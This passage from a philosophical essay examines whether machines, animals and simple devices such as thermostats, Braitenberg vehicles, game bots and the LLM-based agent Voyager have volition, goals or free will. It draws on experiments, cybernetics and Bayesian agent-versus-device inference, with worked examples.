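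Brembs thinks freedom from the stimulus is necessary but not sufficient for free will. Nobody holds a person responsible for harm done by convulsions during an epileptic seizure, however unpredictable they are. Brembs favours a two-stage model, in which one process generates options and another selects among them according to the agent's reasons, desires and character. The unstable process in the fly could be the generator, but the blank-drum experiment could not reveal a selector because the fly had nothing to select for. Another experiment came closer to revealing one: when researchers heated tethered flies each time they began to turn left, the flies learned to turn left less, so they could restrict their own variation to avoid the heat.

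### Human action without a trigger

Research on human volition has also relied on independence from the stimulus, which the knee-jerk reflex lacks. In *Autonomous behaviour and the limits of human volition*, Ota and Haggard accept this "freedom from" an external trigger as one aspect of voluntary action. They complain that many experiments study only this aspect and leave out "freedom to", the agent's ability to pursue its own reasons and goals.

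They designed a game to capture both. Participants chose when to press a key, trying to avoid a collision with a virtual competitor. The timing made it impossible simply to react to the competitor, so the key presses were already free from an external trigger. The competitor ran one of three programs, each of which predicted and punished a different habit:

- pressing at the same time again and again, for example always early;
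- following a sequence, such as early, late, early, late;
- letting the last result decide, by repeating a choice that won and changing one that lost.

People became surprisingly good at avoiding repetition and could also break out of sequences, but they had only limited success in making choices that didn't depend on the last result. A follow-up experiment suggested that they adapted by learning what the opponent was likely to do, without being aware of the pressure on them.

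A random-number generator would show none of the three habits, so it would outscore people on all of these measures of autonomy. Ota and Haggard can reply that the players varied their timing in order to beat an opponent. But then the measures detect volition only in a player already known to have such a reason.

People's unforced behaviour may sometimes vary for no reason. *There Is No Free Won't* concluded that random background fluctuations in the brain may partly cause decisions to hold back an action. How free a choice feels is also not closely related to whether it is independent of the stimulus. In *Brain correlates of subjective freedom of choice*, 23 people saw a series of digits, chose a number and rated how voluntary the choice felt. Their average rating was 4.82 when they chose a number that was not on display and 4.08 when they chose one that was. The difference was not statistically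 significant, but with so few people, the study could easily have missed a real one.

### Which dots look as if they are choosing

Neuringer, Jensen and Piff (2007), in *Stochastic Matching and the Voluntary Nature of Choice*, asked people to judge somebody else's choices rather than their own. Neuringer and Jensen describe the experiments and the theory behind them in *Operant Variability and Voluntary Action* (2010). They hold that voluntary behaviour is both useful and, at times, unpredictable. It can be both, they argue, because animals adjust how variable they are according to what earns rewards. For example, pigeons varied their sequences of responses more when the experimenters rewarded variation more often.

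In the first experiment, participants watched a dot that moved in one of three directions, each representing a gamble like a slot machine. The dot changed colour when it won. Six computer-generated players, called actors, each played six games with different odds. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how well each actor represented the voluntary choices of a human player.

The actors used the same formula with different settings. If an actor has won *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ times on the three gambles, its probability of choosing the first is

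*P*₁ = *w*₁ᵏ / (*w*₁ᵏ + *w*₂ᵏ + *w*₃ᵏ).

The exponent *k* determines how strongly past wins affect the next choice. For an actor that has won 50, 30 and 20 times, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Exponent *k* | Gamble with 50 wins | Gamble with 30 wins | Gamble with 20 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.399 | 0.325 | 0.276 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |

An actor with *k* equal to 1 is a strict matcher, which makes its choices in the same proportions as its wins. An actor with *k* below 1 spreads its choices more evenly than a strict matcher would and is hard to predict, while one with *k* above 1 concentrates on the best gamble. Participants rated the strict matcher highest, and ratings fell as *k* moved away from 1 in either direction. Other participants, told that some of the players were real people, picked the strict matcher as human more often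 than they picked the others.

The strict matcher had won slightly more than its rivals overall, so the researchers tested whether winning made an actor look voluntary. They added one actor that always had information about where a win was available and another that had it 70 per cent of the time. Both won more than the strict matcher but looked less voluntary. Matching alone did not explain the ratings either, because an actor that kept its choices in proportion to its wins by repeating a fixed pattern, such as five of one gamble, two of another and one of the third, was rated lower than the matcher that chose by probability. When the display no longer showed the wins, participants preferred the actors with low *k*, which were the least predictable.

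These results seem to conflict with Ota and Haggard's view that the influence of past results limits autonomy, since past wins govern everything the strict matcher does. Differences between the games explain most of the conflict. Following past wins works on a slot machine with stable odds but loses against an opponent who is looking for that habit. Both pairs of researchers value variation that suits the situation.

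### A program with the favoured pattern

A program that kept three running totals and drew random numbers looked the most voluntary of the actors. It satisfies the simple definition because it can choose differently while the gambles stay the same, but it is simpler than the Quake bot Grunt and does not benefit from its winnings.

Neuringer and Jensen anticipate the objection that observers' agreement about volition does not show that it exists, just as close agreement about what Santa Claus looks like would not show that he exists. They answer that their theory deliberately defines volition through behaviour, so there is no hidden inner event for the behaviour to reveal. But if volition is only a pattern of behaviour, the program has volition too.

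They distinguish built-in variability from variability that adjusts to results. The bacterium *E. coli* swims straight ahead when the chemicals around it are changing favourably and tumbles at random when they are not changing. This variability is useful, but it is a built-in reaction of the whole species. Rats and people can adjust theirs quickly as the results come in. The program can too, at least within its game, because every win changes its probabilities, so this distinction does not exclude it.

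Alternatively, we can treat the ratings as evidence about what looks like choice. Participants judged how well a moving dot represented a human player's voluntary choices, and a record can represent choices well even if nothing made those choices. On this interpretation, the experiment shows what people look for when they attribute choice, but not whether they are right.

### Free will in the eye of the observer

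In 1948 Alan Turing called intelligence an "emotional" concept. He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. The philosopher Proudfoot extends this view to free will, though Turing did not explicitly do so. On this account, something has free will if and only if it appears to have it to normal observers in normal conditions. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent, and colour is the usual example. An object can really be red because it looks red to normal people in good light, although none of its particles is red.

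Proudfoot's main evidence is what Turing said about chance. In a 1951 broadcast he suggested giving a machine the appearance of free will by connecting it to a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He added that this was not really necessary, since a fully determined machine could appear random to anyone who did not know how it worked. He had earlier proposed using the digits of π for the purpose. Proudfoot argues that if apparent randomness works as well as real randomness, Turing cannot have thought that free will required indeterminism. Another Turing scholar, Jack Copeland, thinks that such a machine would merely imitate free will, and calls it a "mere sham", a phrase he takes from Turing. Proudfoot replies that Turing used the phrase only for the case in which behaviour cannot reveal whether anyone has free will. When a machine did something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated,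 Turing was inclined to say that it had originated something.

This account rules out pens and thermostats, which presumably do not look free to anybody. The obvious objection is that observers make mistakes. Proudfoot guards against this by specifying normal observers and conditions, which she finds in Turing's proposals for teaching a machine. The teacher should be competent but not know the details of the machine's inner workings, and should judge it only after a long course of training.

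The safeguard leaves two difficulties. First, the dot experiment shows that verdicts depend on the display, since people preferred one actor when they could see the wins and others when they could not. Somebody has to decide which display is normal. Visible wins seem the better choice because they give the observer more information, but Turing's teacher has to be kept from information of another kind. Second, the comparison with colour weakens. A tomato still looks red to someone who has studied how its skin reflects light, but a machine may well stop looking free to someone who has read its program. Turing himself observed that people are less tempted to call a thing intelligent once they find out the rules of its behaviour. If observers see a machine as free only while they don't know how it works, we may naturally suspect that they do so because of their ignorance.

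### Variation as evidence and as a part of volition

Structured variation is good evidence that a system's surroundings do not determine its behaviour from moment to moment. It is weak evidence of volition, because a rule that uses one number and a program that uses three totals can both produce it. It is stronger evidence in an animal that also learns to increase or restrict its variation, but much of the evidence then comes from the learning.

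Volition does not require behaviour to actually vary. A person who orders the same dish every week because she likes it best chooses it each time, and Neuringer and Jensen agree that voluntary behaviour can be entirely predictable. A more plausible requirement is the ability to act differently when there is reason to. She would order something else if the dish made her ill, whereas the way a die lands does not depend on the consequences. Whether a system has a reason to change depends on its goals, which the simple definition leaves out.

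## Goals, and whose goals they are

Chadderdon restores the missing goal in his revised definition: "Volition is the capacity for adaptive decision-making." He uses "decision-making" to mean that differences in a system's surroundings and internal state determine which action it takes. He explains in an endnote that "adaptive" means only success in meeting a goal, although the word often suggests learning. A system can therefore satisfy the definition without remembering what it did or getting better at it.

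A goal, in this sense, is a target to approach or avoid. A system approaches a target *g* by acting to reduce |*x* − *g*|, the difference between the present state *x* and the target, and avoids it by acting to increase that difference. Chadderdon adds that the target must lie outside the system. Oddly, this means that a man who moves closer to a fire has a goal, but his shivering does not serve one, because its target is his own body temperature.

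The revised definition does not mention "sufficiently similar" surroundings, so there is no need to decide how similar they must be or whether they include the past. A system can now qualify by responding to its surroundings alone. Thermostats qualify with or without hysteresis, since both kinds keep a room near a set temperature. The retractable pen no longer qualifies, because repeated presses bring it no closer to any goal. The lamp with the loose connection and the box that throws a die no longer qualify either. Pac-Man's ghosts have no goal while they are frightened, because the program then steers them at random. They presumably still count as volitional, since the definition requires only a capacity, which a sleeping person also has.

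### How negative feedback produces a goal

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gave an earlier account of goals in machines. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Scientists had come to distrust explanations by purpose, which seemed to let a later event cause an earlier one. Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to keep purpose without that assumption. They called an object's behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else.

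"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" bases its idea of purpose on voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink chooses the purpose of bringing the glass to their mouth, and the muscle contractions follow automatically.

Most of their examples of purpose depend on negative feedback. Feedback means that a system's output affects its later input. Positive feedback adds to the original signal, as in some amplifiers, while negative feedback corrects an error. In a heat-seeking missile, a sensor measures the angle between the missile's heading and the heat source, and the controls turn the missile to reduce that angle. The sensor then measures the new angle and the controls respond again, so the missile can follow a moving target.

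As a simplified illustration, suppose that the target stays still and the missile turns through *k* times its error at each step. If *e*ₙ is the error at step *n*, then

*e*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *k*)*e*ₙ.

An initial error of 8 degrees then develops as follows, with a minus sign when the target is on the other side:

| *k* | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8° | 4° | 2° | 1° |
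| 1.5 | 8° | −4° | 2° | −1° |
| 2.5 | 8° | −12° | 18° | −27° |

In the last row, each correction overshoots by more than the one before. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-following machine that misses its target this way, and compare it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When such a patient carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. He still has the goal of drinking, which shows in the way his errors prompt corrections, so having a goal can't depend on actually getting closer to it.

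A frog strikes at a fly too fast for its eyes to guide the movement once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues class such strikes as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The two statements are compatible only if the information the frog uses to aim counts as feedback.

### Why clocks and rivers fail

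A clock's designer had a purpose, but Rosenblueth and colleagues point out that the clock itself does not move towards any final condition. They say much the same of a gun, which its owner can fire at random. A target-seeking torpedo is different because correcting its course is part of how it works.

Anyone can check this by disturbing the device. An ordinary clock set back ten minutes stays ten minutes slow. A radio-controlled clock compares its time with a broadcast signal and corrects the difference, so it has a goal in the same sense as a thermostat. The revised definition therefore excludes ordinary clocks but not radio-controlled ones.

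Chadderdon says that rivers act spontaneously but have no goals. Yet the water in a river gets steadily closer to sea level, and it flows around obstacles on the way. If reducing a difference were enough for having a goal, the river would have one. But the river's flow is not controlled by error, meaning the difference that remains. If the sea suddenly withdrew, the water far inland would at first flow just as before, whereas a heat-seeking missile turns when its target turns. Chadderdon's definition therefore needs something like the 1943 account of feedback to exclude rivers. It still includes thermostats and heat-seeking missiles, which he places at the lowest level of volition.

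### A goal written nowhere in the machine

A thermostat stores its target temperature, but in his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined machines that seek or avoid things without storing a target. *Planet Braitenberg* (Smart, 2020) describes these vehicles as the basis of thought experiments about how simple control systems can produce rich behaviour. Two of them, 2a and 2b, each have two light sensors and two motors that drive the wheels. More light on a sensor makes the motor connected to it run faster.

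In Vehicle 2a, each sensor drives the motor on its own side. The University of Worcester's *Braitenberg Vehicles* describes what happens when a light is to the right. The right sensor is closer to the light and sends a stronger signal, so the right motor runs faster and the vehicle veers left, away from the light. In Vehicle 2b the wires cross, so the right sensor drives the left motor and the vehicle turns towards the light.

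If *R* and *L* are the strengths of the right and left signals, Vehicle 2b turns right at a rate that depends on *R* − *L*. When the light is straight ahead, the signals are equal and the vehicle stops turning. The difference therefore acts as an error that turning reduces, although no component calculates it or records that the light should be in front. Swapping the two wires reverses the goal. In the resulting Vehicle 2a, turning increases the difference, which is positive feedback.

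Chadderdon counts such robots as volitional because he allows goals to be implicit. Vehicle 2a fits his definition better than it fits the 1943 one, since a machine that flees from lights has no obvious final condition to reach.

Observers can easily read more into these vehicles than is there. Lecture notes from the University of Sussex quote Braitenberg's playful remark that Vehicle 2a is a coward, while Vehicle 2b hits lights "as if it wanted to destroy them". Somebody else might say that Vehicle 2b loves light, and the wiring would be equally consistent with either description. The notes also indicate that both vehicles drive straight at a light that is directly ahead, so Vehicle 2a does not always avoid lights. The wiring supports the claim that Vehicle 2b tends to approach lights and Vehicle 2a tends to avoid them. Any stronger claim about their goals depends on whether ascribing a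 goal helps to explain behaviour.

### The objection that machines borrow their goals

A householder sets the thermostat to 20°C because she wants a warm room. One may object that the goal is hers, and that the thermostat has no more of a goal than a hammer does. Robin Hill, a computer scientist, raises a similar objection in Communications of the ACM. She writes that programmers put a computer's goals there in advance, and that the Go-playing program AlphaGo does not want to win. The program's apparent will is an expression of will that people exercised earlier, on her account.

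Hill defines an act of volition as whatever yields a goal, and then looks for such an act in a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The model consists of symbols, states and rules for moving between states. She finds many ways to represent a goal in it, but none of them shows where the goal comes from. A random change in the machine would not count as an act of volition, because volition is deliberate.

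People probably could not pass this test. A baby does not choose to be hungry. If every goal must come from an act of volition, and every act of volition serves an earlier goal, there can be no first goal. But if the first goals can come from elsewhere, Hill needs another reason to disqualify goals that come from a programmer.

The Quake III bot Grunt shows that a machine's goal can differ from its maker's. Van Waveren chose Grunt's targets, but he wanted to provide an artificial opponent, while Grunt's rules direct it to kill its enemy. He could succeed completely even if Grunt lost every fight. Pinky, one of the Pac-Man ghosts, is a clearer case because the error in its targeting code sometimes sends it towards a tile that nobody meant it to head for. That goal cannot have come from a person. A machine's targets are facts about how it works, and they can differ from what anyone intended.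 This does not imply that reaching the tile matters to Pinky.

Animals did not choose their basic goals either. Chadderdon attributes these goals to evolution, since animals that find food and mates and escape predators are more likely to survive and reproduce. A defender of the objection could say that evolution has no goals of its own, so an animal's goals can only belong to the animal. But breeders selected sheepdogs that herded well because they wanted help with their sheep, and it would be strange to say that a dog's urge to herd belongs to the shepherd.

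Programmers can also shape a machine by a process like evolution, generating many variants and keeping the ones that score best. Chadderdon puts most machines made this way in the same broad class as thermostats and hard-wired robots, because all the learning happens between generations. The programmer still decides what earns a high score, as a dog breeder decides which traits to select. So we can't tell whether a system's goals are its own by asking whether selection or a designer shaped it.

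### Norms that keep an agent in existence

Another approach is to ask what depends on the goal. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed that a genuine agent acts by norms that arise from its own need to keep itself going. They were defining agency, not volition, but their proposal would answer the worry about borrowed goals. They set three conditions for agency.

The first is individuality, which means that the system itself makes the distinction between itself and its surroundings. People decide which parts belong to a clock by what they use it for. A cell's boundary doesn't depend on such a decision, because its chemical reactions produce a membrane that holds those same reactions together. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that a living thing's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". For Chadderdon, a system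 "owns" its internal state as long as the state is inside it, but on Jonas's view there must first be a self to own it. A Pac-Man ghost would fail this condition because its boundary with the game depends on who is describing it.

The second condition is that the agent be an active source of its interaction with the surroundings. The source of the energy does not settle this. Rosenblueth and colleagues had classed a bird's soaring flight as passive because the energy comes from outside the bird. Barandiaran and colleagues regard gliding as an action, since the bird uses small movements to control how the wind carries it. They express the idea in three equations, given here without their subscripts:

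d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

In the first two, the state of the agent, *S*, and the state of the environment, *E*, affect each other symmetrically. In the third, for a limited time, the agent changes *p*, one of the conditions under which it and the environment interact. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall in much the same way, but the diver's own muscles caused the change from standing to falling.

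The third condition, normativity, is that the agent regulate this activity by its own norms. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity, whereas an agent can fail to do what it needs to do. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to several cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
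| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides it to food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts concern particular interactions, so the kitten is an agent when it acts for itself.

Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition describes the organisation that meets all three conditions. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other. Each would tend to run down if cut off from the network. The network also needs certain conditions in its surroundings, and it adjusts how it interacts with them in ways that help maintain some of its own processes. Barandiaran and colleagues call this "adaptive", whereas Chadderdon uses the word for meeting any goal.

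A candle flame and a thermostat each have half of this organisation. The flame sustains itself, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, but it adjusts nothing when the wax runs low. A thermostat makes adjustments, but they sustain the temperature of a room rather than the thermostat itself. The bacterium makes adjustments that sustain itself. It changes how its flagella, the filaments that propel it, rotate, so it tends to move towards the food its metabolism needs, and it dies if it fails to reach food for long enough.

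### What this excludes

The reasoning in *Defining Agency* rules out thermostats and game bots, though the paper names neither. A system does not qualify as an agent if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, for example by optimising a function that somebody else has fixed. A thermostat arguably meets the second condition, since it changes how heat enters the room. But its owner sets the norm, and if the heating fails, the owner gets cold while the thermostat is unharmed.

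Grunt is harder to dismiss, because it retreats when injured and picks up health, as if to preserve itself. But its health is a number in the game. Grunt's program runs equally well whether the number is high or low, and the game brings the bot back after each death. If the game instead erased the program when Grunt's health reached zero, Grunt's existence would depend on what it did. But the programmer would have imposed that dependence, and Grunt would still do nothing to produce or repair itself.

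Ordinary software fails for similar reasons, since people and hardware keep it running. But a program whose activities sustained one another in the right way might qualify. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that patterns of brain activity or habits might also form self-sustaining networks. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, also notes that the three conditions do not mention being alive, and uses this approach to argue that some systems made up of people and machines can be autonomous agents.

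The stricter demand also removes much of the appeal of a behavioural definition. Barandiaran and colleagues say that researchers have to look inside a system to see how it is organised, and that judgements from behaviour alone are much less secure. Someone watching a cell and a good imitation of one move towards food could not tell which was keeping itself alive.

### How a functionalist replies

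A functionalist can accept much of this, because the three conditions concern organisation and a metal machine could in principle meet them. The dispute is over which kind of organisation matters for choice. Chadderdon, a functionalist, attributes goals to a system because of how it selects its behaviour, whether or not its survival depends on the outcome.

A woman whose body and brain depended entirely on machines that other people maintained would no longer keep herself alive, but she could still choose whether to read or sleep. Hunger strikers are the opposite case, because they can keep themselves alive but refuse to. Few people would deny that they choose, although they act against their bodies' needs.

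Barandiaran and colleagues could answer this, because they allow agents to maintain more than their metabolism. A hunger striker may be preserving her commitments or her place in a movement, and the woman on the machines still sustains her habits of thought. But the more kinds of self-maintenance count, the less the account excludes. If commitments and habits are enough for a person, Barandiaran and colleagues would need another reason to exclude a program with self-sustaining habits. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, finds a "problematic ambiguity" in how enactive theory, which bases the mind on the self-maintenance of living things, defines value and norms.

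Self-maintenance plausibly explains how things can go well or badly for a bacterium but not for a thermostat. It is less convincing as a requirement for volition, because it would count the bacterium as volitional and exclude Grunt, although Grunt selects among more kinds of behaviour. Having something at stake and being able to choose seem to be different properties, and the bacterium may have a good deal at stake but very little ability to choose.

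## Agency as the better explanation of behaviour

If everything can be said to have goals, goals cannot separate things that choose from things that don't. People readily ascribe beliefs and goals to machines, and in 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy ascribed beliefs even to thermostats. In List's illustration of such an account, a thermostat "chooses" to switch on the heating because it "believes" that the room is colder than the temperature it "desires". Anyone could similarly say that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground.

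Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Predicting from the physical stance means using the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up instead. Dennett calls anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" an intentional system. This suggests adding a condition missing from the simple definition, that a system chooses only if treating it as an agent explains its behaviour better than treating it as a mechanism.

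Physics explains the stone's path better than agency does, as Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices*. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves unexplained why it follows a parabola, which Newton's physics predicts directly. Dennett thought the thermostat was the simplest artefact that could sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues wanted to make comparisons between agency and mechanical explanations exact, so they devised a way to calculate which explanation is better.

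### Two families of hypotheses

In this scheme, an observer records a system's inputs and outputs step by step, without looking inside it, and then considers two kinds of hypotheses. A device hypothesis maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent hypothesis specifies only a goal, and the observer works out which outputs would serve it.

Each hypothesis gives some probability to the recorded outputs. The observer averages these probabilities within each family, giving more weight to hypotheses that were more plausible at the start. Let *D* be the average for devices and *A* the average for agents. If the two families were equally probable at the start, Bayes' rule gives

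P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under a device hypothesis, the triangle's next move depends on its last move and the kind of square in front of it. There are four possible last moves and six kinds of square (wall, empty and one for each balloon), which gives 24 situations and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. Under an agent hypothesis, the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons, and the observer calculates the best moves towards that balloon from every square. Both kinds of hypothesis allow the triangle to depart from its rule or its best move some of the time.

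A simpler case than any in the paper shows how the formulas work. Suppose the triangle is already moving right and takes ten more steps to the right across empty squares. The magenta balloon is straight ahead, and the other three are directly behind. The triangle is in the same one of the 24 situations at every step. The device family at first treats all four moves as equally likely, so it gives the first step a probability of 1/4. Each step to the right makes another more probable, so the second has a probability of 2/5, the third 3/6 and the tenth 10/13. Multiplying these gives

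*D* = 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13 = 1/286.

For an agent that is heading for the magenta balloon, each of these steps is the only best move. The observer does not know how reliable the agent is, so the first best move has a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3 and the tenth 10/11, which multiply to 1/11. The agent could equally well have been heading for any of the four balloons. The other three goals make these steps so improbable that they add almost nothing to the average, so

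*A* ≈ 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44.

The probability that the triangle is an agent is then about 87 per cent. The agent family explains the behaviour better because a single goal determines the right move at every step, while the device family starts with four moves in unknown proportions.

Now suppose the magenta balloon is also directly behind the triangle. The triangle makes the same ten movements and *D* stays the same, but every step is now a mistake whichever balloon the triangle is heading for. Because neither goal makes sense of the movements, *A* drops to about 1/650,000, and the probability that the triangle is an agent falls below 0.05 per cent.

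### How the triangle's paths came out

Orseau and colleagues report each family's probability as a negative natural logarithm, so a lower score means a better description.

| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
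| Reaches the blue balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The scores for the straight path to the magenta balloon differ by 6.85, so the path is about 940 times as probable under the agent family as under the device family (e^6.85 ≈ 940).

An agent does not have to be efficient. On the slow route, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. Describing the triangle as an agent was still the better explanation of its behaviour, because the balloon was hard to reach.

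Whether the triangle counted as an agent when it changed its goal depended on which kinds of agent the observer considered. For this path, Orseau and colleagues used agent hypotheses that allow occasional changes of goal. When the goal had to stay the same throughout, the agent score rose from 30.30 to 92.14, which was worse than the device score. An observer who considered only agents with fixed goals would therefore have classified the triangle as a device.

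The random path shows that the better of two descriptions can still be a bad one. A hypothesis that gave each move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 100 × ln 4, or 138.63, which is better than either family's score. But the observer can consider only devices and agents, so the calculation gave a 92 per cent probability that the triangle was a device.

The triangle that turned at walls resembles a simple scripted bot. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that someone might say it wants to avoid walls, but they think it no longer seems like an agent once we describe it by the rule that makes it turn. But the four goals they considered did not include avoiding walls, so they never compared that goal with the rule. The experimenter could also steer the triangle through any sequence of moves. We can therefore use the results to judge which description suits a path, but not what produced it.

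### Why the thermostat is on the boundary

For a thermostat, the device description is roughly "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", and the agent description is "keep the temperature close to the setting". Orseau and colleagues judge the two comparably simple, so they treat the thermostat as a borderline case between device and agent.

A more general version of the method gives a hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to write down a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. If the thermostat's two descriptions are equally long and predict the same switching, the probability that it is an agent is one in two. If the agent description is one bit longer, the probability is one in three. Watching the thermostat for longer would not change either probability, because both descriptions predict the same observations.

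AlphaGo's policy network selects moves directly from the position on the Go board. It plays at a high level even without AlphaGo's search through future moves. Used this way, the network is purely reactive, but Orseau and colleagues think it strongly invites the intentional stance. A mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

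So a system can count as an agent without considering the consequences of its moves. It can also count as one without meeting the simple definition. If the network always plays the move it rates highest, it always makes the same move in the same position, so it doesn't meet the strict reading of the definition, although a retractable pen does.

The agent description has only a limited advantage for the Go network, because a device hypothesis can be any program, including one that works out which move best serves a given goal and then makes it. Such a program is longer than the statement of the goal only by the length of a general planner, so the agent description can be shorter by no more than a fixed amount, however complicated the system's behaviour. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising device hypotheses for the time they take to compute. Agent hypotheses can use the planner without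 this penalty, though, so everything might look like an agent. To compensate, the researchers propose a heavier penalty on long goals. An observer cannot determine from a system's behaviour how large these penalties should be.

The short description is also more useful to some observers than to others. A beginner who knows that the network plays to win can predict that it will beat them, but not where it will place its next stone. In the grid, the observer could calculate the best moves exactly, which nobody can do for a full game of Go.

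### List's three conditions

List uses the intentional stance to judge whether a system meets his three conditions for free will. He defines them as follows:

- **Intentional agency.** The system acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of beliefs and desires. Beliefs represent how things are, and desires represent a target state or rank several such states.
- **Alternative possibilities.** The system has more than one course of action open to it.
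- **Causal control.** The system's beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Dennett sometimes dropped the second condition. He cited Martin Luther, who supposedly said "I can do no other" when he refused to renounce his criticism of the Church. Luther's refusal still seems free. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

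Under the third condition, a mental state causes an action only if the action would not occur without it and would occur again with it in similar circumstances. For example, a committee member's intention to vote "yes" meets both requirements when it leads her to raise her arm. The exact state of her brain does not explain the action as well, because she would also have raised her arm if that state had been slightly different. List concludes that the intention controls the action, although the brain implements the intention.

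The first condition seems to matter most. List argues that explaining something as an intentional agent already assumes that it has options. A thermostat's stored bit also controls the heating much as the intention controls the arm, since at 20°C the heating would have been off if the bit had been different. But there is no clear reason to call the bit a belief or a desire.

For Dennett, a system is intentional because its behaviour can be usefully predicted from the intentional stance. List finds this too dependent on the observer. He treats a successful intentional explanation as evidence that the system really has the capacities attributed to it, as a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive. On his view, observers can be mistaken, and a system might be an agent even if nobody has yet found it useful to treat it as one.

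### Chess computers and the burden of proof

This account seems to make a simple chess computer free. The computer considers every legal move and picks the one that scores best on its objective function, a formula that rates moves. List answers that we can explain its behaviour equally well without mentioning choice, by describing it as a system that follows a fixed rule from each position to exactly one next position. He excludes thermostats for the same reason. In his view, we should ascribe free will to a system only if treating it as a choosing agent is "explanatorily clearly superior".

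List seems to disagree with Orseau and colleagues about programs that play board games, since he excludes the chess computer and they count the Go network as an agent. Part of the difference is that they ask only whether a system is an agent, while List asks whether it has free will. He also allows that judgements of free will may come in degrees.

If the two kinds of description do equally well, Orseau and colleagues' method gives a probability of 50 per cent, but List withholds free will. Orseau and colleagues agree with List that the thermostat is a tie, and differ only in what they conclude from one.

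They may agree about the Go network. List says that ascribing free will to an AI system seems warranted if the system is so complex that nobody can practically explain it without mentioning intentions. A huge set of unexplained numbers is a description that nobody can use as an explanation.

The chess computer is a harder case for List. No one could write out List's fixed rule as a table, because there are far too many chess positions. A usable version would say that the computer moves to the position that scores best on its objective function, but this brings back the goal that the redescription was meant to remove. List concedes in a note that one might argue this. If the argument is right, the chess computer has no real non-agential explanation and should be classed with the Go network. He could still exclude it by insisting that a formula for rating moves is too simple to count as a desire,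 but he would then be relying on a view about desires rather than comparing explanations.

### Voyager and a scripted bot

The philosopher Frank Martela argued in 2025 that some existing AI systems meet all three conditions. His main example is Voyager, a program that uses the language model GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft.

*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) gives Voyager's long-term goal as "discovering as many diverse things as possible". Its automatic curriculum proposes tasks, and GPT-4 writes code to carry them out, according to *Navigating the Landscape of Large Language Models* (2024). The system's paper, *Voyager* (2023), says that the system feeds information from the game and any code errors into further prompts to the model. The system also checks whether each task has succeeded.

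In his abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, Martela claims that the "best (and only viable)" way to explain Voyager is to postulate that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He calls this functional free will and says it implies neither consciousness nor an ability to alter physical chains of causes. List considers Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own but does not claim that any current system has free will. He also avoids the word "functional" because it may suggest a lesser free will than some physical kind.

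A programmer who wants to know why Grunt, the scripted Quake III bot, retreated can read the rule that made it retreat. Players may find it helpful to think that Grunt wants to survive, but nobody needs this idea to explain what it does, so List's standard excludes Grunt, as it excludes the thermostat. By contrast, nobody can look up a rule to find out why Voyager wrote one piece of code and not another, because most of the answer lies in GPT-4's numerical parameters.

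However, the lack of a usable mechanical explanation is not enough to justify treating a system as an agent. The weather is also too complicated to trace in detail, but treating a storm as an agent does not help forecasters. Martela also needs to show that ascribing goals to Voyager leads to good predictions. There is some reason to expect this, since an observer who knows that Voyager is trying to make a particular tool can expect it to gather the materials and to try again after an error. But Martela argues from two examples, one of them a fictitious assassin drone, so the case for Voyager rests on the explanation's plausibility, not on a test like Orseau and colleagues' comparison.

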